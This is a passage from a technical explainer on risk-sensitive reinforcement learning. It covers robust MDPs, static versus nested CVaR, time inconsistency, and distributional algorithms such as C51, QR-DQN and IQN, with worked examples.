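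Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a graph of $n$ states in which the agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it visits the starting state. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along the edges, but the probabilities entering each state must also add up to 1. Nature lowers the return by delaying each visit to the start. The lowest conceivable return is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and nature can achieve it only if some route visits every state exactly once before returning to the start. Deciding whether a graph has such a route, called a Hamiltonian cycle, is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the constraint on entering probabilities, which makes nature's choices at different states depend on one another.

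Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming for all possible rewards. (For non-convex sets, the result applies to the set's convex hull.)

### A new limit at every step, or one budget for the run

A designer can apply a risk measure to an MDP in two ways. Static risk applies it once, to the total return. Nested risk applies it at every step, to the immediate reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. With nested CVaR, the value of a state is

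$$V(s) = \max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the random next state. Replacing CVaR by its dual form turns this into the robust Bellman equation with

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \{p : p(s') \le P(s' \mid s,a)/\alpha \text{ for every } s'\}.$$

Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) proves this equivalence for finite runs and extends it to mixtures of CVaRs. An agent that optimizes nested CVaR therefore solves a rectangular robust MDP in which an adversary can multiply the probability of any bad transition by up to $1/\alpha$ at every step.

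Osogami also showed that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving a robust problem in which an adversary changes the model at each step, subject to a KL penalty. The paper's formula multiplies the divergence by the risk parameter, but it should divide by it. Entropic risk has the tower property, so its static and nested versions are the same without discounting.

For static CVaR, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, found a different opponent. Nature multiplies the transition probabilities by factors $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots, \delta_T$, and along every possible run these must satisfy

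$$\delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

For any fixed policy, the static CVaR equals the lowest mean return that nature can cause within this budget. If nature makes a disaster on the first trip twenty times as likely, it uses up the 5% budget on the branch where that disaster happens, so later trips there keep their original probabilities. If the first trip is safe instead, slightly more than the original budget remains, and nature can multiply the chance of disaster on the second trip by 20.4.

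Chow and colleagues let each factor depend only on the time and the current and next states. In general, the factors must depend on the whole run so far, as in Grand-Clément's version, because the remaining budget depends on the whole run. Chow and colleagues also used the remaining budget in a value-iteration algorithm, which can fail to find the best policy.

The two opponents produce very different values for a thousand independent trips by the shortcut. Under nested CVaR, the opponent raises the chance of disaster to 0.02 on every trip, so the agent expects 20 disasters instead of 1 and values the series at −10,200. Under static CVaR, the opponent can make any complete series of trips at most twenty times as likely. The reweighted average is then about 3.5 disasters, which gives the value of about 6,500 found earlier.

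### Penalties instead of fixed limits

Both of these opponents face a hard limit. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, let nature choose any transition probabilities but add a penalty $D$ to the agent's return when they depart from the model. With a reward $r(s,a)$ that does not depend on the next state, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_p \Big[\sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') + D\big(p, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

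If $D$ is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, this is an ordinary robust MDP. If $D$ is the KL divergence divided by $\beta$, it is the recursive entropic equation that Porteus proposed in 1975. More generally, every convex risk measure applied to the next state's value corresponds to some penalty. Zhang, Hu and Li recommend the soft version when a designer has no particular uncertainty set in mind, although the designer must still choose the size of the penalty.

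In many earlier results equating nested risk with robustness to model error, the set of alternative transition models depended on the agent's policy. Zhang, Hu and Li avoid this by applying the risk measure only to the next state and averaging over the agent's random choice of action. The penalty on alternative models then stays fixed as the policy changes, which let them prove that exact policy-gradient ascent reaches the best policy in a finite MDP. This guarantee can fail for the usual nested measures.

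Achab and Neu summarise each return distribution by two numbers, the mean of its worst $\alpha$ fraction and the mean of the rest. They show that the resulting recursion solves a robust MDP in which every state has a worst-case and a best-case copy. They also show that this robust MDP satisfies none of the usual rectangularity conditions.

### Errors that reweighting cannot cover

CVaR and entropic risk can't protect an agent from a disaster that its model considers impossible, because they reweight the model's probabilities and a probability of zero stays zero. Suppose an agent estimates the shortcut's probabilities by counting outcomes over 500 trips. With probability 0.61, it has seen no disaster, and its model then gives the shortcut a certain return of 10. An agent using either risk measure would then take the shortcut at every $\alpha$ and every $\beta$.

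Other uncertainty sets partly fill this gap. A total-variation set lets nature move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability to any state in the model, including states the agent has never reached from the current one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case mean of the shortcut falls from 10 to −0.1. A Wasserstein set can also introduce new outcomes, but it limits the probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels, so it allows less probability for remote ones. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, mention Wasserstein distance as a way to build the set. But their own model excludes events of probability zero, so they suggest KL divergence for it.

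A larger set does not help by itself. If the designer allows the same 1% error on the safe route, that route's worst-case mean falls from 8 to −2.08, and the agent still prefers the shortcut. The set has to reflect that the agent knows more about one route than the other. None of these sets can include a disaster for which the model has no state.

The cap of $1/\alpha$ also suits rare events poorly. At the 5% level, a probability of 0.3 can rise to 1, but a probability of one in a billion can rise only to one in fifty million. Estimates of such small probabilities can easily be wrong by more than a factor of 20.

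Finally, the duality lets one level of $\alpha$ protect against a wrong model or against bad luck, but not both at once. If the true probability of disaster is 0.02 instead of 0.001, the 5% CVaR of −10.2 computed with the wrong probability equals the shortcut's true mean return, but the true 5% CVaR is −394. A designer who wants to limit bad outcomes under a model that may be wrong has to allow explicitly for both model error and bad luck.

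### Choosing the uncertainty set

*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) reports the common criticism that the uncertainty set in robust optimisation is arbitrary and has little theoretical basis. The paper links each uncertainty set to a coherent risk measure and vice versa. This gives the set a clear meaning, but the designer still has to choose a risk level.

The designer can use data to build a confidence region that contains the true model with probability 95%. When the region contains the true model, the robust policy's true mean return is at least as high as its worst-case mean return over the region. The policy therefore achieves at least this worst-case value with probability at least 95%. Proving this is an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes.

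After 500 trips without a disaster, for example, the 95% upper limit on the probability of disaster is about 0.006. If the disaster's return is known to be −1000, the shortcut's worst-case mean is about 4.0, and the agent chooses the safe route. After about 1,500 trips without a disaster, the limit is low enough for the agent to accept the shortcut. Unlike a fixed $\alpha$, this method responds to what the agent has observed, but it still relies on the designer to include the disaster among the possible outcomes.

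Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022) study a weaker kind of robustness in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*. They give conditions under which small errors in the model cause only small changes in the value of the best policy. They also cover errors in the risk measure itself, since people find it hard to state their risk preferences precisely. But a small error in the probability of a rare disaster can still have a large effect, as it did on the shortcut's CVaR.

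### Are rectangular sets too cautious?

Critics object that rectangular sets let nature choose the worst transition probabilities in every state at once. Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative for this reason, and Osogami notes that robust policies are often too cautious. Osogami suggests replacing CVaR with a mixture of CVaRs. With a single CVaR at a small $\alpha$, nature can give good outcomes zero probability, but a mixture that includes the mean keeps them possible while still giving more weight to bad ones.

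Another remedy limits how often the model can be wrong. In 2012 Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed an uncertainty set in which the transition probabilities may depart from the model at most $K$ times in a run. If the chance of disaster could rise to 0.02 on at most 100 of the thousand trips, the series would be worth about 7,070 at worst, instead of −10,200. Dynamic programming still works if the state includes the number of past departures. But as Grand-Clément points out, the agent must then observe the actual transition probabilities at each step, which is seldom realistic.

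Researchers have also tried to reduce caution with non-rectangular sets that link the transitions through shared factors. Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that the benefit is smaller than it seems. When rewards don't depend on the next state, dynamic programming can solve these problems, but each such set can then be replaced by a rectangular one without changing any policy's worst-case value.

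Whether nested CVaR is too cautious depends on the kind of error in the model. Suppose the model puts the chance of disaster at 0.001 on every trip, but the true chance is 0.02. The mean return of a thousand trips is then −10,200, which is exactly the nested value, while the static value of 6,500 is far too optimistic. Static CVaR can't account for this error because it allows no series of trips to become more than twenty times as likely, whereas the error makes a given series with 20 disasters nearly $10^{18}$ times as likely. The rectangular set is therefore the better choice when the agent relies repeatedly on a single wrong number. It is more likely to be too cautious when the model contains many separate estimates, since they are unlikely all to be wrong by the maximum amount in the harmful direction.

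## Why risk-averse agents may abandon their own plans

Maximising static CVaR and maximising nested CVaR can also lead to different actions. An agent that maximises static CVaR may choose the best plan at the start and then prefer to abandon it halfway through, even if the plan accounted for everything the agent has observed since.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose that an agent gets −10 with probability 0.25, which ends the run. Otherwise it reaches a fork, where it can take a sure 3 or a gamble that pays 0 with probability ⅓ and 12 with probability ⅔. The agent maximises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$. At the start, the two plans are worth

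$$\text{sure 3: } \frac{0.25 \times (-10) + 0.25 \times 3}{0.5} = -3.5, \qquad \text{gamble: } \frac{0.25 \times (-10) + 0.25 \times 0}{0.5} = -5,$$

so the agent plans to take the sure 3. If it reaches the fork and calculates again, the worst half of the gamble consists of the 0, with probability ⅓, and a slice of the 12, with probability ⅙. The gamble's CVaR is now 4, which beats 3. An agent that recalculates at every step therefore gambles, and so follows the policy that it ranked lower at the start.

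The reversal happens because the two calculations average over different parts of the gamble. At the start, the −10 fills half of the worst 50%, so the other half covers only the worst third of the outcomes at the fork. In that third, the gamble always pays 0. On arrival, the agent averages over the worst half of those outcomes, which includes some of the wins. To keep to its plan, it would have to lower its risk level from ½ to ⅓ after learning that it had escaped the −10.

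*Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) uses a formal definition of time consistency from the mathematician Andrzej Ruszczyński. Suppose two plans bring the same rewards up to some time, and from then on the second is worth at least as much as the first in every situation that can arise. A time-consistent measure must then value the second at least as highly as the first at the start too. The measure in the example fails this condition because it values the gamble less at the start, even though the plans are equal if the agent gets −10 and the gamble is better at the fork.

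### Committing to a target

One response is to accept the reversal and make the agent keep to its original plan. Dynamic programming can find that plan if the agent remembers enough about the past. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that a single extra number is enough. They started from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which in terms of rewards gives

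$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z^\pi) = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(z - Z^\pi)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed target $z$, the inner problem is to minimise the average shortfall below $z$. That is an ordinary expectation, so it has a Bellman equation once the state includes the part of the target that the agent has still to earn:

$$W(s,z) = \min_a \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W\Big(s', \frac{z - R(s,a,s')}{\gamma}\Big).$$

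Each reward reduces the remaining target, and dividing by $\gamma$ restates it in the units of the next step. At the end of the run, $W$ equals whatever positive target remains. The designer solves this problem for all targets and then searches over one number to find the best starting target.

In the example, the best starting target is 3. At the fork, the sure 3 has no shortfall, while the gamble has an average shortfall of ⅓ × 3 = 1, so the agent takes the sure 3 as planned. It would gamble if the target were above 4.5, but no such target gives a value above −5.

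A plan that is optimal for static CVaR can contain a pointless loss. In a second example, which Bäuerle and Ott state in terms of costs, the agent has an even chance of losing 1 at the next step. If it avoids that loss, it can choose to lose either nothing or 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, both plans have a CVaR of −0.4, because the worst half contains only the runs that lose 1. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the plan without the extra loss, unless the objective also gives the mean a small weight.

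The target method also has practical drawbacks. The target is a continuous variable, and the equation for $W$ gives the agent no feedback until the run ends. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point to a further problem in runs without a fixed end: among bounded functions, the only solution of the equation is zero everywhere, which says nothing about how to act. Their remedy is to pay the agent at each step for the amount by which its reward $r$ reduces the shortfall,

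$$\tilde r = z^+ - (z - r)^+.$$

With a target of 3, rewards of 3 and 12 both count as 3, and a reward of −10 counts as −10. The discounted sum of these adjusted rewards equals the starting target (if positive) minus the final shortfall, so the best policy for each target is unchanged. The new values are bounded, and repeated updates converge to them from any bounded starting point.

Muni and colleagues then round the target to a grid. Their bound on the resulting loss of CVaR is the grid spacing times $\gamma/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$, a factor of 1,980 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. If single rewards can be as low as −10, guaranteeing a CVaR loss of at most 1 would take about four million grid points. That is for the worst case, however, and 5,000 points were enough for their test, a small map where a robot loses 1 per move and 10 for entering a crater. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot switched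 from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. One run of the algorithm covers every risk level, since changing $\alpha$ only changes the best starting target.

The same approach also works for objectives other than CVaR. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a similar running quantity, called stock, to the state. For many objectives that depend on the whole distribution of returns, some optimal policy then depends only on the current state and the stock.

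### Applying the measure at every step

Nested risk measures remove the reversal by changing the objective. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derived dynamic programming equations for these measures, and value and policy iteration methods. Coache and Jaimungal cite Ruszczyński's result that every time-consistent measure is nested, provided a reward already received adds exactly its own amount to the total value and a stream of zero rewards has a value of zero.

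At the fork, an agent with nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ values the gamble at 4. At the start, it treats the fork as a sure 4 and computes a value of (0.25 × (−10) + 0.25 × 4) / 0.5 = −3. It plans to gamble and follows that plan at the fork. However, the CVaR of the plan's total return is −5, not −3. Muni and colleagues note more generally that a nested value need not measure the lower tail of the total return at all.

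In this case the nested agent is the less cautious of the two. Over longer runs, nesting usually has the opposite effect, because its caution compounds. At $\alpha = 0.05$, nesting can multiply the probability of a bad run by up to 20 at each step, and so by up to 20³ = 8,000 over three steps. Suppose a machine has three safeguards, which the agent tests one after another. Each fails with probability 0.05, and the return is −1000 if all three fail and 10 otherwise. All three fail once in 8,000 runs. The mean return is 9.87 and the static 5% CVaR is 7.48, but the nested value is −1000, because nesting raises the probability that all three fail to 1.

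The nested value also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the agent learns the results of all three tests at once, there is only one step, and the nested value rises from −1000 to 7.48 even though no probability or reward has changed. A designer could correct for this by using a milder level at each step, such as $\alpha = 0.368$. Three steps at that level can multiply a probability by at most 20 in total, and the machine's nested value is again 7.48. But if all the danger lies in a single step, as it does with the shortcut, an agent using the milder level treats disaster as only 2.7 times as likely as it is.

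*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) reports the related criticism that nested measures are hard to elicit and justify. A person may be able to say how bad the worst 5% of years can be allowed to get, but choosing what level of CVaR to apply to a CVaR of a CVaR is much harder.

Nested risk fits well into learning algorithms because the value of a state depends only on what follows. Coache and Jaimungal trained neural networks with nested convex risk measures on trading, hedging and robot navigation problems. To estimate risk, their method simulates a batch of extra transitions from every state the agent visits. This requires a simulator that can restart from any state and, as they acknowledge, a lot of computation.

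### Measures with an exact recursion

A designer can also avoid the conflict by choosing a measure for which the static and nested versions agree, but there are very few. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) considers runs of fixed length without discounting, and objectives that change only slightly when the distribution of returns changes slightly. It proves that the mean and exponential utility are the only such objectives an agent can maximise by working backwards and choosing the best action in each state, apart from rescalings that leave every preference unchanged.

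The proof rests on two properties that any such objective must have:

- **Independence:** if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it must not prefer the second after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Otherwise, the best action in one state could depend on what might have happened in another.
- **Translation:** adding the same sure amount to both gambles must not reverse the preference. Otherwise, the best action could depend on the rewards already collected.

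A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that a continuous objective with the independence property ranks gambles by the average of some utility function. If the objective also has the translation property, that utility function must be linear or exponential. CVaR has the translation property but lacks independence. In the fork, the agent prefers the gamble to the sure 3, but mixing each with a 25% chance of −10 reverses the preference.

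An agent with entropic risk follows its original plan at the fork. It gambles if its $\beta$ is below about 0.357 and takes the sure 3 if its $\beta$ is higher. The size and probability of the loss it might have suffered make no difference.

The result still holds if the agent tracks the entire distribution of returns from each state, because the agent lacks information about the past. The target method adds that information to the state, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Marthe and colleagues note that this requires much more computation.

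Even with exponential utility, discounting can lead an agent to abandon its plan. The plan uses a smaller $\beta$ at later steps, so an agent that recalculates later with its original $\beta$ may choose differently.

### Tracking the risk level

Chow and colleagues tried to make the agent remember its current risk level instead of a target. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to put on a grid, and they hoped that one table would serve every starting level. Their method builds on a result by Pflug and Pichler for a fixed policy:

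$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\xi \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(Z \mid s').$$

Nature again chooses the factors $\xi(s')$, up to the usual cap of $1/\alpha$. If it makes a state more likely, the risk level there rises in proportion. In the first example, nature doubles the probability of the −10, and the fork's factor falls to ⅔. The risk level at the fork is then ⅓, the level the agent needed in order to follow its plan.

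To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level inside this minimum. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this step is wrong. In their counterexample, an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it always gets 10.

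The agent has only two deterministic policies, and Hau and colleagues show that randomizing between them can't beat the better one. If the agent plays safe, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, its CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

To see where the 4 comes from, let $w$ be the probability that nature gives to the first state. The risk level in that state is then also $w$. The table shows each policy's value for three choices of $w$.

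| Nature's choice of $w$ | Play safe | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A policy's CVaR is the lowest value in its column, 0 for playing safe and −14 for gambling. These minima occur at different values of $w$. The algorithm instead takes the better policy in each row and then looks for the lowest result, which is 4. In symbols, it replaces the left side of

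$$\max_\pi \min_\xi\,(\dots) \;\le\; \min_\xi \max_\pi\,(\dots)$$

with the right side. The left side describes the real problem, in which the agent fixes a policy and nature then chooses the worst weights for it. On the right, the agent sees nature's weights before it acts. A real agent never sees them, because they are only a device for calculating the CVaR. At $w = 0.6$, the algorithm also rates the two actions in the first state as equally good, so an unlucky tie-break would give a policy with a CVaR of −14 and a reported value of 4.

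A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove this error. Several later papers had relied on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues found a worse fault in a similar decomposition for EVaR, which can overestimate the value of even a fixed policy. The target method is unaffected because it involves only maximisations, over the target and the policy, and their order doesn't matter.

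VaR avoids this problem for the same reason. An agent can achieve a VaR of at least $z$ if it keeps the probability of a return below $z$ to at most $\alpha$. It chooses both its actions and how to divide this allowed probability among the states it may reach. In the counterexample at $\alpha = 0.25$, the agent can achieve a VaR of at least 10 by gambling in the first state, because the return then falls below 10 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. However, VaR ignores how far the return falls below $z$, so this recursion does little to protect against disasters.

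### No single policy for every risk level

Godbout and Durand examined why the reported value can differ from the true CVaR of the policy that the algorithm returns. Suppose that, in the counterexample, the policy for the first state is to play safe at risk levels up to 0.6 and gamble above that. Starting from $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent arrives with a level of 0.6 and plays safe. The true worst case for playing safe is $w = 1$, which corresponds to a risk level of 1. But at that level the policy is to gamble, so the algorithm scores this case at 40, rules it out as the worst, and reports a value inflated by an action that the agent never takes.

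Godbout and Durand proved that the reported value is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. The two values are always equal for a policy that does not depend on the risk level.

They also proved that no other algorithm can find a single policy based on state and risk level that works for all starting levels. In a version of the problem with three actions, agents starting at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. A table indexed by state and risk level can store only one of them. Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each risk level of interest. That advice applies to policies that track the risk level. The method of Muni and colleagues covers all levels with one table because it tracks the remaining target, which can differ between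 agents with the same current risk level.

### Is the inconsistency irrational?

An agent that recalculates its static CVaR at every step can lose money and get nothing in return. In the first example, it would pay up to 1.5 at the start to have the gamble removed, since that raises its value from −5 to −3.5. At the fork, it would pay up to 1 to get the gamble back. A trader who charged 1.4 and then 0.9 would collect 2.3 and leave the agent with the gamble it already had.

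This is a strong argument against recalculating but a weaker one against static CVaR, because an agent that commits to its plan never buys the gamble back. Bäuerle and Ott point out that once the agent has set its target, it is minimising an average shortfall, and its later choices are consistent as long as it updates the target correctly. The reversal appears only if the agent discards the target and derives a new one from $\alpha$. People find it hard to commit like this, but a designer can store the target in a program's state.

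A more basic objection is that the committed agent's choice depends on an event that can no longer happen. A −10 that it has already escaped makes it turn down a gamble it now prefers. Bäuerle and Ott cite a definition by Alexander Shapiro that rules this out by requiring that an action not depend on paths the agent knows are no longer possible.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the risk measure is for. If a hospital applies one policy to 1,000 patients, about 250 of them actually get −10, even though no patient who reaches the fork is among them. The worst-off 500 average −3.5 if those who reach the fork take the sure 3, and −5 if they gamble. A hospital that cares about the worst-off half should therefore keep to the plan. An investor who goes through the process once and reaches the fork has avoided the −10, so it is much less clear why that loss should still count. Haskell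 and colleagues report the argument that static measures are easier to specify and match people's sense of whether a final outcome is acceptable. This argument fits the hospital better than the investor.

Commitment has another drawback where disasters are possible. If an agent has had such bad luck that its remaining target exceeds anything it can still earn, every extra unit of reward reduces the shortfall equally, so the agent maximises its mean return. In the earlier example, an agent with a remaining target of 13 would take the shortcut rather than the safe route. This is correct under the original CVaR, but the agent stops being cautious after things have gone badly. A designer who wants it to stay cautious then needs nested risk, or entropic risk without discounting.

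## Learning the whole distribution of returns

To compare actions by CVaR, an agent needs the distribution of returns from each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates that distribution from sampled transitions, much as Q-learning estimates the mean return.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a fixed policy afterwards. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the equation

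$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a,S') + \gamma Z(S',A'),$$

where $S'$ is the random next state, $A'$ is the action the policy takes there, and the $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy.

Suppose again that the agent reaches the junction in one step with a reward of −1, then takes the shortcut, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The return from the start is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 with probability 0.999 and −1 + 0.9 × (−1000) = −901 with probability 0.001. The mean is 7.09, as before, but the agent now also learns that it has a 0.001 chance of a return of −901.

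For a fixed policy, the agent can start from any guess at the distributions and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the guesses converge to the true distributions in Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between matching quantiles. Each update multiplies the largest remaining distance by at most $\gamma$. Total variation distance, which measures only how much probability two guesses place differently, may not shrink at all. For example, if one guess puts a return at exactly 0 and another puts it at exactly 1, discounting by $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces their Wasserstein distance from 1 to 0.9, but their total variation distance stays at 1.

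When the agent also improves its policy, the means still converge at the usual rate, but the distributions may not. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, with numbers added, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a coin flip that returns 1.01 or −0.99. The flip is slightly better on average, but if the agent's estimates of its two outcomes are both 0.02 too low, the agent chooses the sure 0. After one update, its distribution for the preceding state is also a sure 0, which is 1 away from the correct distribution, so the error has grown from 0.02 to 1.

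If two actions have the same mean return, the agent may switch between them forever, and the return distribution changes with each switch. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result that the distributions converge if the optimal policy is unique.

### C51

A program can't store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm needs a way to approximate one. The three best-known algorithms extend DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games using Q-learning with a neural network.

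C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes 51 possible returns and learns a probability for each. In the Atari experiments the values were evenly spaced from −10 to 10. After a transition to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the action in $s'$ with the highest mean return and takes the estimated distribution for that action.
2. It moves each fixed value $z_j$ to $r + \gamma z_j$, and clips the result if it falls outside the range.
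3. It divides the probability of each moved value between the two nearest fixed values, giving more to the closer one. This step is called the projection.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the KL divergence between the projected distribution and the network's own prediction.

For example, with $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the fixed value 2.4 moves to 3.16. This lies between the fixed values 2.8 and 3.2, so 3.2 receives 90% of its probability and 2.8 receives 10%. The split preserves the mean but spreads the distribution slightly. Clipping is a more serious distortion for tail risk, because an agent with this range would record the shortcut's −1000 as −10.

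C51 also left a gap between theory and practice, because the convergence proof uses Wasserstein distance but the algorithm minimises KL divergence. Bellemare and colleagues did not train on Wasserstein distance because minimising it over sampled transitions generally gives the wrong answer. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that convergence depends on the update and the projection together bringing distributions closer. C51's update and projection do this as measured by the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities.

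### QR-DQN and a worked update

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the scheme. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the values. It represents a distribution by $N$ values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, each with probability $1/N$, where $\theta_i$ estimates the quantile at level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/(2N)$. After a transition, the agent draws a return $z'$ from its estimate for the next state, forms the target $y = r + \gamma z'$, and applies

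$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}[y < \theta_i]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y<\theta_i]$ is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. Suppose $N = 4$, $\eta = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $r = -1$ and $z' = 10$, so that $y = 8$.

| Level $\tau_i$ | Old estimate | Is $y$ below it? | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | no | +0.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.375 | 6 | no | +0.15 | 6.15 |
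| 0.625 | 9 | yes | −0.15 | 8.85 |
| 0.875 | 12 | yes | −0.05 | 11.95 |

The lowest estimate rises by 0.05 whenever the target is above it and falls by 0.35 whenever the target is below it. These movements cancel out when one target in eight is below the estimate, which makes it the 12.5% quantile. The size of the gap makes no difference, so a target of −901 would lower the lowest estimate by 0.35, just as a target of 1 would.

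This update minimises a loss that, unlike the Wasserstein distance, gives unbiased gradients from samples. Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the update combined with the quantile approximation converges. The designer no longer has to specify a range of returns. QR-DQN compares every estimate with every value for the next state, instead of sampling one of those values, and smooths the loss near zero. On Atari it used 200 quantiles, the lowest at a level of 0.0025, so even a perfectly trained version would miss a disaster that occurs with probability 0.001.

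### Implicit quantile networks

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed list of quantile levels. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a level $\tau$ as an extra input and returns the estimated quantile at that level for each action.

At each update, the algorithm draws one set of random levels for the current state and another for the next state. It computes the difference between target and estimate for every pair of levels and applies the same kind of quantile loss as QR-DQN. To act, it averages the network's output over 32 random levels and chooses the action with the highest average. Eight levels in each set gave most of the long-run benefit.

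Because the network estimates each quantile separately, the basic method can produce a 30% quantile that is higher than the 40% quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists later variants that enforce the correct order, and one that learns expectiles alongside quantiles.

### The Atari results

The three algorithms became well known for their scores on 57 Atari games. The table, from the 2018 paper on IQN, gives each agent's best score during training as a percentage of a human baseline. Rainbow combines C51 with several unrelated improvements to DQN.

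| Agent | Mean over games | Median over games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% |
| IQN | 1019% | 218% |
| Rainbow | 1189% | 230% |

The means depend heavily on a few games. Bellemare and colleagues first published a mean of 1010% for C51, then found that they had let runs of one game, Atlantis, continue past the usual 30-minute limit. Correcting that game alone lowered the mean to 701% and left the median unchanged.

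All of these agents chose the action with the highest mean return, so it isn't obvious why learning the rest of the distribution helped. It would not help if the distributions were stored in a table and updated exactly, because their means follow the ordinary Bellman equation. Bellemare and colleagues concluded that the benefit must come from how distributional learning interacts with function approximation, and offered several guesses. Predicting many probabilities may give the network more to learn from than predicting one number. Gradual changes to a distribution may keep the policy from flipping between actions. The loss may also be easier to minimise.

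The 2018 paper tested the first guess. If the extra predictions were responsible, an IQN that used only one random level in each set should have performed about as well as DQN. Late in training, it still scored about three times as high as DQN on six games, which surprised the researchers. This is evidence against the guess but doesn't rule it out, because the level changes with each update, so the network still learns the whole distribution over time. QR-DQN's gain is also hard to attribute, since its designers changed both the optimiser and the loss. *Estimating Uncertainty with Implicit Quantile Network* (2024) repeats another proposal, that a single average is a noisier target in a random environment, but doesn't test it.

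### Choosing actions by risk

Once an agent has learned the distribution, it can easily compute a risk measure from it. With $N$ equally likely values, CVaR is the average of the lowest $\alpha N$ of them, and any spectral measure is a weighted average of the sorted values. An IQN can estimate CVaR by drawing its random levels between 0 and $\alpha$, instead of between 0 and 1, and averaging the quantile values at those levels.

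Dabney and colleagues tested risk-sensitive policies with IQN on six Atari games. An agent that maximised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but somewhat worse on Qbert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did clearly worse than the risk-neutral one on three of the six. The researchers suggest that risk aversion may help an agent stay alive, which earns points in many games. Since they scored all the agents by average return, the experiment doesn't show whether risk aversion improved the worst runs.

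It is also unclear what an agent optimises when it chooses the action with the best CVaR in each state. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that this rule can achieve neither the best static CVaR nor the best nested CVaR, even when the best policy depends only on the current state.

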